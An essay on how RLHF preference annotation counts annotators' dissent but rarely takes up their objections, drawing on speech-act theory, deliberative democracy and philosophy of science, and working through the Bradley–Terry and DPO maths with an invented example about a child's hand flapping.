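# Counting Dissent and Taking It Up in the Human Feedback That Trains AI

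## Two things that can happen to a dissenting judgement

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay or invite people, known as annotators, to compare answers that a model has written, then adjust the model to write more of the kind that annotators preferred. Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Sometimes an annotator objects instead to the answers on offer, the question she is asked about them, or the instructions for judging them. Even if the developer records her vote fairly, they may have no way to act on her reason for objecting.

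In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how to stop his autistic son flapping his hands. The model writes two answers. Answer A sets out four methods step by step, while answer B gives fewer methods in a warmer tone. Ten annotators read both and are asked, "Which answer is more helpful?" Seven prefer A and three prefer B. One of the three adds in the comment box that neither answer should assume the flapping must stop.

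The developer's software then stores the parent's message, with answer A as preferred and answer B as rejected. Perhaps it also stores the seven-to-three split. The split counts the objector's vote the same as anyone else's but leaves out her comment, so from the split alone nobody could tell her apart from the two people who just liked B's tone.

There is some support for her point. Hand flapping is a form of what many autistic people call stimming, repetitive movement or sound that is often calming. For *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’* (2019), Kapp, Steward and colleagues interviewed about thirty autistic adults in England. Most described stimming as comfortable or calming, and they objected to treatment meant to eliminate it. Kapp and colleagues also cite an earlier online survey of 100 autistic adults, of whom 72% stimmed to reduce anxiety. These are small groups of adults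 speaking for themselves, and their answers can't settle what is best for a particular boy, who might be hitting himself in the face, but they do make the comment worth reading.

The setting is also realistic. In *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for parents of autistic children on 400 questions from parents' online groups. The study's own authors, all experienced clinicians, rated the answers 4.74 out of 5 for usefulness on average. The meaning of such a score depends on the aim the rater has in mind. A clear method for stopping the flapping is useful to a parent who wants it stopped, whether or not the flapping needed to stop.

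If somebody had taken up the comment, it could have changed the set of answers the annotators chose from. The developer could have had a third answer written that asks what the flapping does for the boy and offers help if he is hurting himself. Annotators could then have compared it with A.

It could also have changed the question. "Which answer is more helpful?" doesn't specify whether the answer should help the parent or the child. A developer might ask about each separately, or add a question about whether either answer rests on an unjustified assumption.

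The dissenting judgement could also have changed the rule, the written statement of what a good answer is. Suppose the developer's guideline (the instructions for annotators) defines a helpful answer as one that does what the user asks, completely and clearly. By that definition, the seven are right and the objector is off topic. A new definition might require an answer to point out when a request treats harmless behaviour as a problem. That would affect every comparison where the same issue comes up, not only this parent's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public document on how its models should behave, makes a related argument for writing such rules down. It argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and that people have nothing specific to dispute if those words are the only rule.

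### How a judgement reaches the model

The developer first writes the guideline. Annotators read it, compare answers and record which they prefer. In the simplest process that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes, the developer then combines the judgements where several people have judged the same answers, for instance by majority rule. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In further training, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Either way, after enough comparisons like the one about flapping, the chatbot will suggest methods when a parent asks how to stop it.

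According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A dataset may also include critiques, but the common format has no field for them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how the reward model therefore gets a single signal about which answer was preferred and no information about the criteria behind the choice.

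Real projects sometimes collect the reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. The researchers then kept the three scores that agreed most with one another, averaged them and rounded the result. If the five scores for a pair were −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, for example, the closest three would be −2, −2 and −1, and their average would round to −2, so the two people who preferred the second answer would not even be counted. Where the closest three still differed by more than two points, the researchers discarded the pair because they thought the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something.

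How would the objector have fared there? She could have chosen "Neither response is valid", and a single such choice removes the pair from the data. That is a real power, but all it can do is delete. Nobody writes a third answer, and the guideline stays as it was. The guideline also has a checkbox for an answer that should have addressed a false premise in the prompt, which looks made for her. But annotators may tick it only when the omission makes the answer confusing or misleading, and not when the answer follows a natural reading of the prompt. "How do I stop him flapping?" has a very natural reading. (A stricter annotator might have skipped the task altogether, since the guideline excludes requests for medical advice.)

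*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tried feeding the reasons into training along with the scores, using an earlier dataset. The model learned to write out an annotator's justification and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same set-up trained on the verdicts alone scored 90.0, and the best conventional reward models scored higher still, so the reasons didn't help in that format. But RewardBench's makers had already marked one answer in each pair as the right choice, so a model could hardly earn points for noticing that both answers share a mistake.

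Written rubrics and AI judges now do part of the annotators' work. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. In the arrangement that *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an AI judge takes one answer and one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. A simple way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j s_j,$$

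where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training then raises that score.

A rubric separates criteria that a comparison would combine into one verdict, so it is obvious where an objection could be added. But a judge can do little about an objection unless the list changes. A rubric for the parent's question might have three criteria: gives practical methods (weight 3), explains the methods clearly (2), and is kind to the parent (1). Answer A might score 6. An answer that kindly explains why the flapping may be worth leaving alone would score 1, and even a careful judge, human or AI, would have to give it that score until somebody added a criterion.

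An AI model can write the rubrics instead of a person. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, compared with 35.9% for one trained with rubrics that an AI model wrote using reference answers. Training on an AI judge's ratings without a rubric gave 23.9%. A developer who goes by these figures has a good reason to use rubrics but little reason to pay people to write them, and people who aren't hired as annotators have no chance to dissent.

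### Counting and uptake

Counting, or aggregation, means combining judgements by a fixed procedure that treats each one as a vote or a data point, weighted or not. Uptake means recognising an objection as an objection, considering the reason for it, and being able to change the options, the question or the rule because of it. The term has a history in the philosophy of language, democracy and science.

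An objection in this sense is a claim, with a reason, that something is wrong with the options, the question or the rule. A dissenting judgement is any judgement that differs from the majority's on the same item, with or without a reason. The same person often makes both, as in the example, but one of the seven who preferred A could have written the same comment.

Counting dissent better never amounts to taking it up. A developer can record the 70–30 split instead of a plain win for A, which preserves real information, and can give more weight to annotators who know the subject at first hand. If the objector is autistic and her vote counts ten times, B wins by twelve to seven. But B also assumes that the flapping must stop, so no weighting of votes between A and B can express what she wrote.

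Uptake doesn't require agreeing with the objector, either. Suppose the person in charge of the guideline reads her comment, looks into it and replies that parents often have reasons they don't mention, that a chatbot that questions every request would be insufferable, and that the definition of "helpful" will stay. The objector may think this a poor reply, but it is still uptake if a better argument could have changed the definition. If the definition was never open to change, the reply is only a courtesy. The objector can also get what she wanted without anyone taking up her objection, for example if the developer adds a third answer next month because a new model happens to write one.

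A fair count is often the right procedure. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might have, and counting makes some sense in each. If they are extending the developer's own view to cases the developer has no time for, a stray vote is mostly noise, and the developer may overrule all the annotators. If they are supplying evidence about a fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports the majority. For example, if eleven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, majority rule is a familiar way to settle disputes among people with equal standing, especially if those who lose one vote can expect to win others.

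All of this assumes that the annotators are answering a question worth asking. Seven votes out of ten are decent evidence that A is the more helpful of two answers about how to stop flapping, but no evidence that flapping should stop, because nobody asked the seven about that. Perhaps most of them would have agreed with the objector.

Developers' most likely objection to uptake is the time it takes. A dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference has some 40,000 pairs with at least three written reasons each, or about 120,000 short texts. Reading them at a minute each would take 2,000 hours. Most will explain why one answer is clearer or more accurate than the other, which the scores already reflect well enough. It is therefore more sensible to ask that objections to the task have some way to reach a person who can change it than to demand uptake for every comment.

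### Five questions to ask of a process

It is easier to tell whether a process has such a route by taking these questions one at a time. A process can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Can the objector state a reason? A scale from −3 to 3 leaves no room for one. A comment box does, though a box that asks why one answer is better than the other invites a different kind of reason from hers.

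2. Does anyone read it as an objection? A reviewer might open the comment and conclude that the annotator misunderstood the job. In that case somebody has read her words, but as a sign of poor work.

3. What may it change? The least it can do is remove the item. Beyond that lie the options, the question and the rule, and often different people control each. A supervisor who can replace an answer may have no say over what "helpful" means.

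4. Does the objector get an answer? Without one she can't tell whether somebody weighed her reason and rejected it or never saw it, and she has no chance to correct a misreading.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? Say the developer does change the definition of "helpful", after 20,000 comparisons. The seven-to-three win for A is still in the data, and so are all the other judgements that annotators made under the old definition. A reward model trained on the whole set will learn from both definitions mixed together. To avoid that, the developer would have to find the older pairs in which a parent's request took such an aim for granted, and ask annotators to compare them again.

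## What counts as taking up an objection: speech acts, deliberation and scientific criticism

A reviewer who files the annotator's objection as a misunderstanding of the job may have understood every word but failed to recognize that the annotator was objecting. Philosophers of language, democratic theorists and philosophers of science have all studied this kind of failure, and they all use the term "uptake", though they mean different things by it.

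### Speech acts

J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) argues that a speaker usually performs three acts at once. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what she does in uttering them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by uttering them, such as persuading or alarming somebody. One of Austin's examples is an objection. A man says "You can't do that" (the locutionary act). In saying it he protests (the illocutionary act), and by saying it he may stop the other person, bring him to his senses or merely annoy him (the perlocutionary act).

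The annotator's comment about the flapping divides the same way. It means that neither answer should assume the flapping must stop. In writing it, she objects to the options. As a result, someone might write a third answer or a new guideline, or a supervisor might get irritated.

Austin also claimed that the illocutionary act itself needs an effect on the audience. A speaker hasn't warned people unless they hear what she says and take it in the right way. He called this securing uptake, which requires only that the hearer understand the meaning and force of the words. A supervisor who thinks "she's objecting to both answers" and then deletes the comment has still given the objection uptake in this sense. Many illocutionary acts, such as offers, also invite a response by convention, but Austin treated the response as a second act.

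Rae Langton, in *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993), and Jennifer Hornsby built an account of silencing on Austin's claim about uptake. In their central case, a woman says "No" to sex and means it as a refusal, but the man doesn't recognise it as one. If refusing needs uptake, she hasn't refused, even though she used the right words and nobody gagged her or punished her for speaking. Langton calls this illocutionary disablement, and she and Hornsby argue that pornography helps to cause it by shaping what men take a woman's "No" to mean.

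Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, restates the idea using a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Some rules impose duties, and people who break them face a penalty. Other rules confer powers, such as the power to marry or make a will. People who don't meet the conditions of these rules face no penalty, but their act is void. For example, a black South African who tried to vote under apartheid could have marked a piece of paper, but it wouldn't have been a vote.

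Annotation software works by rules of this second sort. They make a click on A count as a preference for A. Nobody forbids annotators to write comments, but no rule makes a comment count as an objection. Langton adds that people who lack a power may not bother trying to use it, so an empty comment box doesn't prove that annotators are content.

The claim about pornography has less support than the distinction. Langton cites Coy, Kelly and colleagues (2013), who presented young people in England with fictional stories of sex without consent. Some said that a girl who had said no was saying yes with her top. This is evidence that hearers can override a speaker's words, but it doesn't show where they learned to do so. Langton also grants that she still lacks an account of the social rules behind ordinary speech acts, which include protest and criticism.

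Daniel Jacobson, replying to Langton in 1995, pointed out that if the woman hasn't refused, then the man who carries on hasn't overridden a refusal, so on Langton's theory she seems to lose the complaint she most needs. Alexander Bird later argued that refusing doesn't require uptake. Someone who turns down an invitation by letter has surely turned it down, even if a vain host reads the letter as a coy yes. Hornsby and Langton answered Jacobson that the absence of a refusal isn't consent, and that the man commits rape because the woman didn't agree. Mari Mikkola defends their position against Bird in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011). The dispute continues in Harrison and Tanter's *Whose Uptake Matters?* (2024), which discusses the problem sexual refusal poses for theories on which the hearer's uptake largely determines what the speaker has done.

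For objections to a training task, Jacobson and Bird's view seems more convincing. It's safer to define an objection by what the objector does, which is to make a claim and give a reason, whether or not anyone recognises it. If an objection existed only once somebody recognised it, a developer who taught reviewers to file all such comments under "annotator error" could truthfully report that no one had objected. Langton and Hornsby are still right that failing to be recognised differs from failing to persuade, because when nobody recognises an annotator's objection, nobody has considered and rejected it.

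Quill Kukla's *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014) describes another possibility, in which a woman follows the standard conventions for one speech act but, because of how her hearers take it, performs a different and less powerful one. Barba (2022) gives the example of Celia, a factory manager whose fellow workers are all men. She gives orders in the usual tone for orders, but the men take them as requests, and many of them don't comply. She has therefore asked a favour, whereas she would have done nothing if her orders had simply misfired. Speaking more plainly may not help. In Barba's other example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Collins takes Elizabeth Bennet's refusals for flirtation and becomes surer of this as she becomes firmer.

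This describes the parent example better than silencing does. Once the dataset records the objector as a vote for B, her objection counts as support for an answer she thinks is wrong. If the developer trains on the split, her vote may lead the reward model to rate a warmer way of telling parents how to stop flapping slightly higher than the majority did. Langton complains in passing that people now reduce speech to "data", which is almost literally what happens here.

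It is less clear whether the objector has suffered an injustice. Kukla grants that nobody fully controls the force of what they say. The injustice arises when members of a disadvantaged group systematically can't perform a speech act they are entitled to perform. Townsend, in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*, extends the account to groups whose standing to speak about their own affairs is hard to deny. A paid annotator's standing depends on her role. In one of the three roles that Coyne distinguishes, she only extends the developer's own view to more cases, so the developer can answer that it never asked for her opinion of the guideline. That answer is much weaker if the developer recruited her to represent the public, or because she is autistic.

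Celia's workers misinterpret her when she speaks, but in annotation the people who designed the form decided how to take every comment before anyone had written one. Training reviewers to listen better therefore won't help much unless the form changes too.

### Deliberation

If the seven who preferred A had read the objector's comment before voting, some of them might have changed their votes or asked for a third answer themselves. Deliberative democrats think this affects whether a vote has any authority. In his preface to Bohman's *Deliberazione pubblica* (1996), the Italian edition of *Public Deliberation*, Claudio Corradetti contrasts their view with that of the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter saw democracy as a method by which voters choose between competing elites. He doubted that ordinary people could deliberate rationally and wanted to confine them, as far as possible, to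 choices like yes or no. An annotator choosing between A and B has much the same role that Schumpeter recommended for citizens.

Jürgen Habermas gives priority to communication in which people try to reach an understanding, and holds that legitimate decisions depend on an exchange of reasons that others could accept. Joshua Cohen argued in 1989 that a result is legitimate if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. Both keep voting but object to relying on it alone, because counting votes takes preferences as they stand. A preference that would survive hearing the other side then counts the same as one that rests on something the voter never thought about. The preferences of seven people who never wondered whether flapping is harmful may well be of the second kind.

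Bohman sets a less demanding standard than agreement among equals. He sees deliberation as a dialogue in which one person's reasons prompt responses from the people she addresses. They needn't all end up with the same reasons, as long as each side can recognise itself in the outcome and is willing to go on cooperating. Uptake in this sense requires a response as well as the understanding that Austin requires. Bohman also offers a measure of deliberative inequality that applies to annotation. He calls a group politically poor if it can't get a public discussion started. Annotators may be poor in this sense even if they answer thousands of questions, because they may have no way to raise one themselves.

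Mary Scudder gives the fullest definition in *The Ideal of Uptake in Democratic Deliberation*. She defines uptake as the fair consideration of the arguments, stories and perspectives that citizens share, and argues that deliberation gets its democratic force largely from uptake rather than from inclusion or influence. The three can occur separately in a training project. A developer can include ten thousand annotators and consider none of their reasons. If two hundred of them complain about the flapping prompt, a manager might remove it just to stop the emails, which would give them influence without uptake.

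Requiring that an objection be *able to change* the options, the question or the rule is stricter than Scudder's definition of uptake, and Scudder might suspect that it makes influence a condition again. Suppose a quality reviewer with no say over the guideline reads the comment twice, looks up some research on stimming and concludes that the objector is right, but has nobody to tell. She has given the comment fair consideration, so this looks like uptake by Scudder's definition, though not by the stricter one.

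Scudder's side has some merit, since the reviewer did everything a listener can do, and it seems odd for the quality of her listening to depend on how the company is organised. But Scudder is writing about citizens, who can vote on what they hear and so have some power to decide. In annotation, the people who listen often lack that power. "Able to change" adds back a condition that a democracy more or less supplies already. It doesn't require actual influence either, since an objection can get uptake and still fail.

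Scudder's definition is also better because it covers stories. Strictly defined, an objection needs a reason, but an annotator might write only "my brother flaps when he's happy". A fair reader can easily infer the reason from that. Scudder also warns that people struggle to take up what others tell them, especially when they disagree. A reviewer who wrote the guideline is probably the best placed to change it but the least inclined to hear that it's wrong.

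### Scientific criticism

The philosopher of science Helen Longino builds change into uptake. She thinks that opinions become knowledge by surviving criticism from several points of view, and in 2002 she proposed four norms for a community in which criticism can do that work. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, set them out:

- Venues: there are recognised public forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
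- Uptake: the community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs, theories and procedures change over time in response to criticism.
- Public standards: people evaluate theories and practices by publicly recognised standards, which critics can challenge too.
- Tempered equality: arguments persuade on their merits and not through their authors' money or position, and the community treats every member as able to contribute.

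Because the uptake norm concerns change over time, it applies to the community as a whole rather than to each exchange. Longino's scientists can reject a hundred criticisms and still meet it, though they probably don't meet it if they have rejected every criticism for twenty years. Such a norm suits a training project, where most objections will be mistaken or trivial and nobody could reasonably demand that each one change something.

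The norm about standards helps with a puzzle from the parent example. If her objection is off topic under the guideline's own definition of "helpful", the objector seems to have no way to argue for it. Longino allows people to criticise one standard by appealing to others that they hold constant for the time being. The objector could accept that answers should be accurate and shouldn't harm third parties, and use those standards to argue that the definition of "helpful" is too narrow.

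Under tempered equality, some views can deserve less attention than others. Longino's example of someone outside the conversation is a creationist who wants scientists to accept creationist claims as knowledge but won't expose them to criticism. Critics also have to be open to changing their minds. An annotator's claim to attention weakens if they keep posting the same complaint and ignore the replies. Longino accepts that all four norms are ideals.

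King and colleagues worry about a mistake people make before discussion starts, which they call misidentified dissent. Whoever frames a dispute sorts people into those for and those against without finding out what kind of disagreement they have. Some disputes concern facts, and evidence can settle them. In others the parties have conflicting interests, and the best they can do is bargain. Sometimes the parties' worldviews differ so much that they don't accept the same sort of evidence. But informed and sincere people can also agree on what would count as a good argument and still reach different conclusions. King and colleagues call this unsettled dissent, and they think people too often mistake it for a clash of worldviews and give up on it.

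One of their cases is the kirpan, a symbolic dagger that Sikhs wear. In 2011 the Quebec National Assembly, which doesn't allow weapons, barred it from the building on security grounds. According to King and colleagues, Sikhs argued that a kirpan isn't a weapon, and none argued that religion should outrank security. Quebec nevertheless championed the ban as a defence of secularism, and a disagreement over whether the kirpan is a weapon became a conflict over the place of religion in public life.

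To prevent such mistakes, they separate a person's view of a proposal from her view of its purpose, assuming for simplicity that each proposal has just one. Suppose the proposal is to train the chatbot to answer as A does, and the purpose is to give parents practical help. Four annotators might judge as follows.

| Position | What the annotator thinks | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Full assent | Parents need practical help, and A gives more of it. | A |
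| Attenuated assent | Practical help isn't what matters here, but B's warmth sounds fake. | A |
| Full dissent | A worried parent needs comfort more than methods. | B |
| Attenuated dissent | Parents need practical help, but neither answer should assume the flapping must stop. B is slightly less pushy. | B |

The votes split two against two. Nobody could tell from them that the last annotator shares the developer's purpose and that a third answer would probably satisfy her. King and colleagues think most serious misidentifications involve people in her position.

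The wording of a question can make it hard to object to what the question assumes. The Kluane First Nation in the Yukon has had to negotiate with the Canadian government in the language of property, which fits badly with its own understanding of land. King and colleagues imagine a court that offers a Kluane leader ownership of a huge territory, expecting the whole group to look after it. The group might welcome the aim but still have to object, because the offer assumes a kind of ownership that they don't endorse. Objecting would make them look more hostile than they are. An annotator is in a similar position if she has to call one answer "more helpful" before she can dispute what "helpful" covers.

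A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake. King and colleagues note that some people present a financial or political interest as scientific doubt, as has happened with climate change, while others accept the climate science and dispute only the policies. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the subject and usually a follow-up question.

### The case for counting

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting on moral grounds, arguing that counting votes is a way of respecting people. People who think carefully about justice still disagree about it. A vote gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have while everyone else's has the same, and no one has to pretend to agree or defer to somebody who claims to know better.

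This is a serious problem for uptake, because whoever reads the objections decides which reasons are good, a power no annotator has. If she rewrites the definition of "helpful" because one person in ten convinced her, the seven who preferred A can fairly ask why her judgement overrode theirs. The best reply is that Waldron's voters are mainly legislators, who can debate a bill and propose amendments before they vote on it, while annotators can only vote. Voting theorists have studied how much power comes from choosing the options. A developer could also ask all ten annotators to vote on the revised answers or the new definition. Uptake would then affect what they vote on, but the count would still determine the result.

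Lynn Sanders objects in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that deliberation favours people who already argue in the calm, orderly way that others recognise as reasonable. King and colleagues add that seemingly harmless norms of civility can shut out the ways oppressed groups speak. They also draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who describes how prejudiced listeners give some speakers too little credit, and how a group can lack the shared concepts to explain its own experience. An annotator who has never come across the word "stimming" may feel strongly that both answers are wrong but be unable to write why, so her comment may count for less than a professor's even though her click counts the same.

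Iris Marion Young shared much of this worry, but she wanted to widen deliberation to include stories and rhetoric instead of giving it up. In annotation, that would mean accepting a rough sentence or an anecdote from an annotator and making the reader responsible for asking what the annotator meant by it.

Fluent writers would still have an advantage, but the developer could at least check whose objections succeed, and worry if all the successful ones come from people with degrees.

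The evidence on whether discussion changes minds is mixed. King and colleagues cite research in which like-minded groups became more extreme after deliberating. They also cite Simon Jackman and Paul Sniderman, who found that opposing arguments in everyday political discussion had little effect on people's later beliefs. Corradetti, by contrast, reports that participants in organised deliberation usually change their opinions enough to reduce the initial disagreement. The settings may explain much of the difference. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a representative sample of citizens gets moderators, briefing materials and access to experts. King and colleagues point out that this gives a good deal of control to whoever chooses the moderators and materials. A developer running such a process for its own guideline would have that control.

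Answering objections also becomes harder as the group grows. If each of $n$ people is to answer every other, they must write $n(n-1)$ replies, which is 90 for ten annotators and 999,000 for a thousand, whereas a vote takes only $n$ clicks. Deliberative theorists have met the same difficulty, and King and colleagues describe a shift in their attention from whole democracies to groups small enough to manage. A developer can avoid most of the replies by answering each distinct objection once. If a thousand annotators raise forty different objections to a guideline, the developer needs to write only forty answers. But the annotators then hear only from staff and never from one another, which falls well short of Cohen's agreement among equals.

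### Three strengths of uptake

Uptake can be stronger or weaker, and it helps to have names for the differences.

Recognition, the weakest form of taking up an objection, means understanding that the annotator is objecting and to what. This is roughly Austin's uptake, with the attention to kinds of dissent that King and colleagues recommend. A developer who files the comment under "disputes the premise of both answers" rather than "prefers B" has recognised the objection.

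A reasoned answer is a stronger form of uptake than recognition. Somebody considers the objection fairly, as Scudder requires, and tells the objector what they concluded and why. "Thank you for your feedback" doesn't qualify, and neither does an accurate summary of the objection, which shows only that somebody recognised it.

Openness to change is stronger than recognition or consideration because it adds the "able to change" condition. Only the three together count as full uptake. Full uptake doesn't guarantee an answer, since a developer might read an annotator's comment and rewrite the guideline without telling the annotator, who would go on believing that nobody had listened.

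Openness is also the hardest of these to check from outside, because a rule that stays the same may have survived good criticism or may never have been open to change. Longino's norm suggests looking at the record over time, for example to find a dated revision of the guideline along with the criticism that prompted it. If annotators have objected for three years without any such revision, the guideline is probably closed to criticism, even if they have received courteous replies.

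## A split vote in preference training

The standard way of training a reward model counts the three votes for B along with the seven for A, and produces a compromise between them that is easy to calculate.

### From ten votes to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, or reward, $r$, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

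$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes least surprising. The loss for one vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the usual version in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which averages this over all the comparisons. For the ten votes about flapping, with $\Delta$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$, the total is

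$$L(\Delta) = -7\ln\sigma(\Delta) - 3\ln\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -7\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr) + 3\,\sigma(\Delta) = 0.$$

This gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, so the fitted gap is $\Delta = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) states the general result that if a share $\eta$ of annotators prefers A, the best gap is $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$.

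The two terms of the slope push the gap in opposite directions. When the gap is 0.85, each vote for A pushes it wider with a force of 0.3, because the model already gave that vote a 70% probability. Each vote for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.7. The seven votes for A and the three votes for B each add up to a force of 2.1, so the gap stays where it is. A dissenting vote therefore pushes more than twice as hard as a majority vote, but the objector's vote pushes exactly as hard as each vote from the two people who liked B's tone.

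It matters a good deal that the developer keeps all ten votes. If the developer took the majority first and stored only "A preferred", $\eta$ would be 1 and there would be no best gap at all. The loss would keep falling as the gap grew, until other comparisons or some deliberate limit on training stopped it. (Other comparisons matter anyway. A real reward model is a neural network that scores every answer with the same parameters, so its gap for this pair also depends on what annotators chose in similar ones.)

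### From a score to a chatbot

The developer next trains the chatbot to write answers with high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the chatbot might drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in the best possible result, the chatbot writes each answer $y$ to a given prompt with a probability proportional to

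$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model writes the answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If A and B are the only two answers and the reference model is equally likely to write either, the odds of B against A are $(3/7)^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight β | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
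| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot writes A and B in the same proportions as the ten votes. With a weight of 0.1, the same votes lead it to write B about twice in 10,000 answers. The developer chooses the weight, and the annotators never see it.

Reproducing the split vote doesn't always make a chatbot better. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of people believe, and nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. But a low penalty weight suppresses a minority's good points as much as its mistakes.

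Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, does not use a separate reward model. Its ideal result is the same because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it still includes the penalty through its use of the reference model. The tug of war is also the same. DPO weights each comparison by how badly the chatbot currently predicts it, so at the balance point the seven votes again count 0.3 each and the three count 0.7 each.

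### The voting rule inside the loss

With two answers, preference training works like a vote in which the margin matters. With more than two, it follows a particular voting rule, which the developer probably didn't choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

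The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose the developer adds answers C and D, two clumsier versions of B. The seven people who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the three who prefer B rank them B, C, D, A. A still beats every other answer by seven to three, so its Borda count is 0.70. B loses to A but beats C and D by ten to zero, so its count is $(0.3+1+1)/3 \approx 0.77$, and B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores would predict that about 57% of people prefer B to A, although only 30% do. Whoever supplies the extra answers can therefore change the result without anyone changing their mind about A and B.

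The seven could make A win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C and D to B, B's count would fall to 0.30, below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators under this rule can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

They are more concerned about what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college and asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority avoid a little boredom, but poorer students may lose a great deal of money. If leaving out the grant benefited 80 students by 1 point each and harmed the other 20 by 10 points each, the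 group would lose 120 points overall, but the vote would still be 80 to 20 for leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the problem doesn't arise if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the trained ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. They also prove that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

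### Other ways to count

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions as hidden rules for combining people's preferences. Such a rule can be changed. An, Nakshbandi and Du design losses that approximate two majority-based voting rules. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. With the four answers above, both would put A first again, and neither does much for a minority. Copeland's rule ignores margins, so a seven-to-three win counts the same as ten to nothing.

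*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead assigns each group of annotators its own reward model and trains the chatbot to make the worst-off group's average reward as high as possible, less the usual penalty. Suppose A is worth 1 to the seven and 0 to the three, and B the reverse. If the chatbot writes A with probability $p$, the seven get $p$ on average and the three get $1-p$. Without the penalty, the lower of the two is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the minority answer appears half the time, and would do so even if the majority had 700 members. *MPO* (2025) notes that several reward models are expensive to train and that balancing competing aims makes training unstable. Somebody also has to decide which groups exist, and a person whose group isn't on the list gets no protection.

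Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in rewards to hidden context. That share was 11% when they trained it on the helpfulness judgements alone and 23% when they trained it on the harmlessness judgements alone.

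They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring near the bottom of the range was essential, because the distributional models that scored answers by their average did worse than the ordinary one.

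Siththaranjan and colleagues also advise developers to manually review the answers with the widest ranges, which is the part of these methods that comes closest to uptake. A wide range might lead a developer to the flapping prompt and then to the comment. But an objection may not widen the range at all. If all ten annotators had preferred A and one of them had written that neither answer should assume the flapping must stop, the votes would still have been unanimous.

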